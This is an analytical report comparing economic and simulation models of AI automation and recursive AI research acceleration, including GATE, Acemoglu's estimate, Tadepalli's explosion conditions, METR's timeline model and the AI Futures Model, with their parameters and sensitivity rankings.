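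GATE's uncertainty option instead lets the planner suspect that automation will stop at some share of tasks. All the possible paths are identical until they level off, so the planner still knows how much compute each automatable task takes. In the documentation's example, the planner starts with a 50% probability that automation stops at half of all tasks, 30% that it stops at 80%, and 20% that it reaches all of them. Once AI has automated more than half of tasks, the last two probabilities rise to 55% and 45% in the documentation. The paper uses the standard rule, which rescales them in proportion and gives 60% and 40%. With either rule, the planner spends less at first than one who is certain of full automation, and automation comes later.

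### The research wedge

A second option, the research wedge ξ, accounts for benefits of research that a company can't capture because others can use its ideas. The default is 8, with a range of 2 to 20. According to Epoch AI, the planner plans as if research spending were 1/ξ of its true amount, and the model then carries out the plan with the true returns. According to the documentation, however, the true returns fall as well.

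With a λ of 0.14, the wedge does surprisingly little. Dividing spending by 8 lowers the perceived payoff from an extra dollar by about 25%. If faster progress is worth as much to the planner as before, research spending falls by 29% and progress slows by 5%. Even a tax that cut the payoff eightfold, and research spending by 91%, would slow progress by only 29%. A higher λ would give the wedge more influence. (The formula that Epoch AI prints for the payoff omits a factor of 1/ξ. Read literally, it would make an extra dollar of research look more attractive, the opposite of what the text describes.)

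GATE's range for ξ allows only underinvestment in research, but Golub questions whether the wedge should always imply this. Companies also ignore the harm their AI might do to others, and they may overinvest to get ahead in a market where the winner takes nearly everything.

### Reviews, and assumptions that no parameter can vary

Golub's main criticism is that ρ stays constant throughout a simulation. He expects the relation between people and AI to change as AI improves, for instance from AI assisting experienced workers to supervising or replacing them. He warns that many of the model's qualitative predictions may be "fragile to a dynamic rho". The effect could be large. With a constant ρ of −0.65, the ceiling on the labour composite rises from about 6 to 345 as automation goes from 50% to 90% of tasks. If ρ had fallen to −2 by then, the ceiling would reach only 32. An analysis that draws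 one value of ρ for each run would not test changes like this.

Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is more critical. Greenblatt thinks GATE explains how AI revenue pays for more chip factories better than earlier models did. But he considers some of its assumptions "fatal" because they effectively ignore AI that works faster or better than people. He also notes that the model has no category for computation used for experiments, which he thinks currently exceeds what companies use for training or useful inference.

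GATE's equations support the first complaint, because AI can speed up research only by making the economy richer. If output rises tenfold and research keeps the same share, progress accelerates by 38%. In Davidson's model, AI adds directly to the research workforce, which allows a far larger speed-up. The lack of this direct effect in GATE may explain why Greenblatt found its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median forecast. If so, his disagreement with Epoch AI is mostly about the model's structure and would not show up in a ranking of GATE's parameters.

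By default, GATE also assumes that AI can eventually do every task, including physical ones, and that it needs no robots to do so. Most sensitivity tests don't vary these two assumptions. The uncertainty option can lower the maximum share of tasks AI can do, which changes the long run more than the transition. If AI could never do more than 80% of tasks, the labour composite could still rise about 60-fold, provided workers could move between tasks. If capital kept pace, that would be enough for 20 years of growth at 20% a year, after which the remaining human tasks would hold growth back. Epoch AI therefore sees similar dynamics for a while even without full automation.

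GATE also holds general productivity constant, so AI never discovers a better drug or manufacturing process. Epoch AI left out these productivity gains partly because they would often produce unbounded growth, which the planner's calculation can't handle, and it acknowledges that the omission may make the results too conservative. Leaving out robots and other equipment has the opposite effect. Golub would add new kinds of work for people, which might appear as AI takes over the old ones. The model does not show how these errors compare in size.

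### Acemoglu's much smaller estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), with almost none of GATE's parameters. He used a standard result for small changes in an economy:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably affect just under 5% of tasks within ten years and cut their costs by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7% over the decade. The two inputs matter equally, since doubling either one doubles the result. His calculation leaves out T, the FLOP gap and the returns to research, because he took the share of tasks from studies of which work AI could do and where using it would be profitable.

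Such inputs cannot produce even the low end of GATE's results. Growth of 6% a year instead of 3% makes output a third larger after a decade. To produce that gain with cost savings of 14%, AI would have to affect more than 200% of tasks, which is impossible. Even if AI cut the cost of its tasks to zero, it would have to perform tasks that make up a third of the economy. The formula is less accurate for changes this large, and it leaves out the extra investment that higher productivity would attract, but correcting for either would still leave the gain far below a third when AI affects only 5% of tasks.

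The disagreement is mainly about how many tasks AI will take over in ten years. Once automation begins to rise in GATE's default case, each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. At that rate, AI would reach Acemoglu's 5% of tasks after about a third of an OOM, or roughly four months if effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year.

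## Monte Carlo studies of automated AI research

GATE and Davidson's model simulate a whole economy. Several newer studies model only the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. These studies draw uncertain inputs from stated distributions, but they predict different things: whether the acceleration sustains itself, when AI takes over the research, or how much progress follows.

### Two conditions for an explosion

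Tadepalli models research at a company whose chips and human staff stay fixed. AI progress helps this company in two ways. Better capability lets AI do a larger share of the research tasks. Better efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do, so the AI workforce grows. If a model that already writes code starts writing better code at the same cost, that counts as efficiency.

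Tasks are complements, and the company divides its people and chips among them in the most productive way. Research output then has two upper limits:

- human staff + AI workforce
- human staff × (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The second is the ceiling for mobile workers from the theory section. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and an AI workforce equal to 10,000 more. If AI can do half the tasks and σ is 0.61, the ceiling is just under 6,000 researchers' worth of output, however many AI workers the company adds. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, the ceiling rises above 100 million, but the company still has only 11,000 workers' worth of labour to spread over all its tasks.

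Capability gains and efficiency gains cannot replace each other. If AI does not become more capable, the tasks that only people can do hold research back. Efficiency gains are also needed to enlarge the AI workforce, because progress slows if the workforce stays the same size while ideas get harder to find.

Each limit has its own returns to research, with labour as the research input:

- efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input
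- capability returns = k × software share × growth of time horizon / [(1 − σ) × growth of research input]

The tail index k converts time horizons into shares of work, and the software share is the part of horizon growth that would continue without more chips. Efficiency returns are the software r of earlier sections. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. A software intelligence explosion occurs in the model only if efficiency returns and capability returns both exceed 1. It doesn't require AI to take over every research task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

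With baseline inputs, efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. This is barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep the pace from falling. Capability returns are 3.45. Each doubling of research cuts the human-only share by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

### The simulation

Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently, 200,000 times. Growth rates are continuously compounded, so 0.92 means a 2.5-fold improvement in a year.

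| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Log-normal |
| Growth of research labour | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Log-uniform |
| Time-horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Log-normal |
| Software share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Uniform |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Log-uniform |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Uniform |

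The results are:

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition holds in 7%, and neither holds in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the ranges span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency returns are lower than capability returns, which happens in 80% of draws, because this comparison doesn't depend on exactly where either one lies relative to 1.

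The median for capability returns is well below the baseline because the ranges for k and σ lie mostly below their baseline values. The midpoint of the draws is about 0.99 for k, compared with a baseline of 1.31, and about 0.42 for σ, compared with 0.61. If the baselines are right, the capability condition is more likely to hold than it appears in the simulation.

### Why efficiency growth dominates

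Efficiency growth has a first-order Sobol index of 0.45 for whether an explosion occurs. The index is 0.11 for growth of research labour, 0.02 each for k and σ, 0.01 for the software share, and 0.00 for time-horizon growth. Learning the values of these last five inputs together would remove 24% of the variance.

The remaining 31% (1 − 0.45 − 0.24) comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. Such interactions are unavoidable when the outcome is yes or no. If efficiency grows at 0.92 a year, for example, whether its returns exceed 1 still depends on whether research labour grew by more or less than that, and the range allows both. With its interactions included, efficiency growth has a total index of 0.76.

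An explosion occurs in 0% of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. In the slowest fifth, efficiency growth is below about 0.66, close to the lowest possible growth of research labour (0.64), so the efficiency condition almost always fails. In the fastest fifth, efficiency growth is above about 1.29, which is higher than the highest possible growth of research labour, so the efficiency condition always holds. The other 15% of draws in that group fail the capability condition.

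Time-horizon growth scores zero even though it enters the capability formula directly, partly because the outcome is whether an explosion occurs, not when. The capability condition is also usually met by a wide margin. At the median of 2.01, moving horizon growth across its range changes capability returns from about 1.6 to 2.5, and neither value is near the threshold. That range is also narrow, spanning a factor of 1.5, compared with 3.6 for k.

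The weight that Tadepalli gives each measurement of efficiency matters more than any of these five inputs. His baseline average of 0.92 a year gives half the weight to the measurement based on prices for running AI models (1.17) and a sixth each to language-model training (0.99), computer vision (0.92) and the scale-independent part of training gains (0.09). Equal weights would lower the average to 0.79 and baseline efficiency returns to 0.92. Dropping the scale-independent figure instead would raise those returns to 1.26.

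The spread of the distribution also leaves out most of the disagreement between these sources, because Tadepalli sets it by averaging the uncertainty that each source reports or that he assigns to it. The estimate of 0.09 therefore lies far outside the range from 0.42 to 2.02, although its source has a sixth of the weight. If he had picked one of the four sources at random for each draw, in proportion to its weight, about a sixth of the draws would have failed the efficiency condition almost automatically. This would probably have strengthened his main finding that better data on efficiency would be the most valuable.

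The data also cover different periods. The research labour data are mostly from late 2022 onward, while the price-based efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025, so the lag described earlier may make efficiency returns look too low.

### Inputs that the simulation leaves out

Returns to hardware research can't affect these results, because the model holds the stock of chips fixed. It also leaves out experiments, so chips are used only to run AI researchers. Tadepalli describes the paper as a theory of how AI labour contributes to an explosion, not a full account of computing power.

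The earlier calculation on experiments shows roughly how much this matters. If experiments make up a third of research input and the supply of chips is fixed, the returns to extra labour fall by a third. The share of draws that meet the efficiency condition would then fall from 56% to about 22%, even with the measured growth of research input left unchanged. If experiments make up two thirds, the share falls to about 1%. The weight of experiments could therefore rank above efficiency growth, but modellers can calculate a Sobol index only for the inputs they vary.

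The model represents research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments, only as efficiency. It would count AI with better taste than any human as a more efficient way of doing a task that people can also do. The model therefore cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which other forecasters consider the most likely kind.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

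Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculate that the feedback from current AI systems is too weak to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

Tadepalli writes that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues focus on measuring how strongly AI progress feeds back into research, without deriving this from a detailed model of tasks. This approach requires fewer assumptions but makes historical data harder to use. Better measurements would need information that companies mostly keep private. Chan and colleagues want to know how developers divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

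A weak loop today is compatible with an explosion later. In Tadepalli's model, the strength of the feedback at any moment works out at

feedback = w × efficiency returns + (1 − w/a) × capability returns

where a is the share of tasks AI can do, and w is the percentage by which research output rises when the AI workforce grows by 1%. Progress accelerates when the result is above 1. If AI labour is too scarce to cover all the tasks it could do, people keep doing some of them, and only the efficiency term remains. The table uses the baseline returns:

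| AI workforce, relative to human staff | Feedback if AI can do 26% of tasks | Feedback if AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Equal | 1.59 | 0.54 |
| 10 times | 2.97 | 0.98 |
| 100 times | 3.34 | 1.63 |

If AI can do 26% of tasks, the loop crosses the threshold of 1 once the AI workforce is about 60% as large as the human staff. Raising the share to 90% without adding AI labour weakens the loop, because the same chips are spread over more tasks. A measurement above or below 1 at one moment therefore may not show what will happen next.

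### A date for nearly full automation

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts a date, using only eight parameters. In this model, chips and staff grow along preset paths. Staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. With this report's symbols, software efficiency follows

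growth rate of efficiency ∝ (staff / share of tasks left to people)^λ × (chips)^ζ × (efficiency)^−φ

Here ζ is the exponent on computing power. AI labour never runs short, but the tasks left to people can't be replaced at all (σ = 0). The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute and approaches 100% without reaching it.

In METR's simulations, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032. By 2035, most simulations show software at least a thousand times as efficient and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high. METR ranks the inputs by setting each in turn to a series of values and recording the median date while the others vary at random. This method is closer to a Sobol index than ordinary one-at-a-time analysis is.

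A higher φ (drawn from 0.3 to 1) and slower automation delay the date most. The parameter for slow automation, drawn from 1.5 to 4.2, is equivalent to a FLOP gap. Going from automating 20% of tasks to automating 99% takes 3.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute at the fast end of the range and 10.9 at the slow end. A φ of 0.9 gives a median date of 2034, so a date after 2036 would require both a high φ and slow automation.

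The split of research input between labour and computing power makes little difference to METR's forecast, although it could determine whether an explosion occurs when chips are fixed. Both inputs grow quickly in the forecast, so reducing the weight on one shifts it to another fast-growing input. Computing power accounts for most of the research input and labour for 12% to 35%, so raising automation from 50% to 99% would by itself speed up research by a factor of only 1.5 to 4.

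METR's model can't produce a software intelligence explosion for any parameter values in its ranges. With chips and staff fixed, progress accelerates only if λ divided by the slowness of automation exceeds φ. That ratio is at most 0.35/1.5, or 0.23, while the lowest φ is 0.3. The implied capability returns are therefore at most 0.78, compared with Tadepalli's baseline of 3.45. Much of the difference arises because Tadepalli divides past progress by the growth of labour alone, whereas METR attributes most of research input to computing power.

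METR also fixes current software progress at a fivefold improvement a year, so the input that dominates Tadepalli's results never varies in this model. Using that value in Tadepalli's simulation would raise efficiency returns to 1.87 at baseline and keep them above 1 in every draw. METR does name the measurement of algorithmic progress as a key uncertainty behind its dates, along with the relationship between effective compute and the automation of real tasks.

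### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is much more detailed, with 33 parameters by METR's count. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its model divides the future into three stages:

1. AI learns to do all of a company's coding. An "automated coder" could replace the entire coding staff while using 5% of the company's computing power.
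2. AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, and so can do all of AI research.
3. AI improves itself without needing people, up to superintelligence or until progress fades.

For the first stage, the model extrapolates METR's time horizons to the length the forecaster thinks an automated coder would need, and calculates the effective compute required to reach it. It then allows for automated research and for slower growth in chips and staff. AI labour and experiments are slight complements, so a shortage of experiments limits how much automated coding can help.

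The date the automated coder arrives depends heavily on the shape of the horizon trend. If AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite, so Kokotajlo and his co-forecaster Eli Lifland expect each doubling to be easier than the last. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a purely exponential trend delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. An exponential trend with the recent doubling time of about four months gives 2030. According to METR, varying how much easier or harder each doubling gets can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

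A simplified calculation shows how this parameter interacts with the required horizon. It starts from a 12-hour horizon and a first doubling time of four months, assumes a working year of 2,000 hours, and leaves out changes in chips, staff and automation.

| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
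| 3 working years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 100 working years | 2.6 years | 4.7 years | 9.4 years |

Even a hundredfold increase in the requirement adds less than a year if doublings get easier, but it adds six years if they get harder. Neither input has a reliable estimate. Kokotajlo says he can't tell whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month at 80% reliability or a horizon of 100 years.

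In early 2026, the forecasters cut the required horizon from three years to one and changed other inputs. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The shorter horizon takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which saves about six months if each doubling takes four months. By this rough estimate, it accounts for only about a third of the shift.

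Earlier changes to the model's structure moved the date much further. With central inputs, the group's previous model, published with its scenario *AI 2027*, predicted a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone, in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five years to:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
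| Weaker effect of early automation on research | 2 years |
| Slower growth of computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments included as an input | 1 year |

Part of the two-year item corrects a mistake in the old model, which left out diminishing returns. As a result, AI that doubled research effort would have doubled the speed of progress forever. Monte Carlo analysis of the old model could not have revealed the mistake, because every simulation used the same equation.

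### Taste as the source of acceleration

After the automated coder arrives, time horizons no longer drive the results. Extra coding helps less and less because experiments become the bottleneck, and fast progress then depends on choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Project tests whether improvements in taste alone, with no additional chips or coding, would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. That depends on three inputs:

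- how much more the best researchers get from each experiment than the median researcher does
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly ideas get harder to find

In the returns notation, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The central values give an r of 0.248/0.315, or 0.79, so each doubling takes about 20% longer. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as quickly as assumed in the *AI 2027* model, with each taking at most 0.7 times as long as the last.

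The project says its forecast is now slower mostly because it changed its estimate of how quickly taste improves. It now bases that estimate on how fast AI has moved through the human range on various measures. Such comparisons have the weakness discussed earlier for Go.

Progress can stay fast even if the acceleration fades, because the supply of chips also grows in the model. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance that it arrives within three. He raises these chances to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

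Unlike Tadepalli, the AI Futures Project assumes a correlation between inputs, because its forecasters expect AI that improves quickly at coding to improve quickly at research taste too. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doubling times that shrink faster than in the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share in the full set. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right, because a later start would give companies time to accumulate chips, which might make the subsequent acceleration faster.

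### How large an explosion would be

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI has automated AI research, with the stock of chips fixed. They estimate how many years of progress at the recent pace would fit into a short period. The result depends on the initial jump in research speed, the returns to research, and how far software can improve. They conclude that an intelligence explosion would probably fit more than three years of AI progress, but probably not more than ten, into less than one year.

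The next table uses the law of research progress to show how the jump and the returns work together. It gives the software progress made in the first year after automation, measured in years of progress at the old pace. It assumes that efficiency had been growing 2.7-fold a year, that λ is 0.4, and that automation immediately multiplies the speed of research. The values of r are Davidson and Houlden's low, central and high estimates, with labour as the input.

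| Initial jump in speed | r = 0.4 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 5-fold | 2.3 | 6.1 | Reaches the limits of software within 9 months |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 16.5 | Reaches the limits of software within 5 months |

With a twofold jump, varying r changes the first year's progress by a factor of little more than two, and crossing r = 1 makes no visible difference. With a tenfold jump, r determines whether the first year brings three years of progress or reaches the limits of software progress. If it reaches the limits, the size of the explosion depends on how far away they were. Tadepalli's simulation includes neither the jump nor the limits, because neither affects whether his two conditions hold.

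The AI Futures Project objects that Davidson and Houlden express every improvement as a larger number of parallel AI workers, which it considers a less natural unit than research taste. It also points out that their model can't account for growth in a company's supply of chips.

### Why the rankings disagree

| Study | Outcome | Chips | Most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Whether an explosion occurs | Fixed | Efficiency growth, then growth of research labour |
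| METR | Date of 99% automation | Growing | φ and the slowness of automation |
| AI Futures Project, first stage | Date of an automated coder | Growing | Shape of the horizon trend and the required horizon |
| AI Futures Project, later stages | Whether taste alone speeds up progress | Fixed for this test | How quickly taste improves, how much it varies, and φ |

The studies disagree most clearly about how much time horizons matter, because they measure different outcomes. A slower horizon trend delays every milestone in both the AI Futures Model and Tadepalli's model, but Tadepalli's simulation doesn't record dates, so it counts a late explosion the same as an early one.

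The ranges given to the parameters also explain part of the difference. The AI Futures Project lets the horizon trend bend upwards or downwards, which can change a forecast by decades. Tadepalli assumes constant growth and varies only its rate, by about 20% either way. But Tadepalli gives efficiency growth a wide range, while METR gives it a single value.

METR finds so little effect from labour's share of research because of how it treats chips. That share would matter a great deal if the supply of chips stopped growing, because labour would then be the only input that AI could expand. Tadepalli in effect sets the share to 100%.

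None of these rankings covers delays that extra research effort can't shorten. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If each generation of AI required such a run, there could be at most four generations a year, however large the AI workforce became. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this allows. Kokotajlo also wants to examine such delays, because the AI Futures Model currently assumes that computing power for experiments will be the bottleneck.
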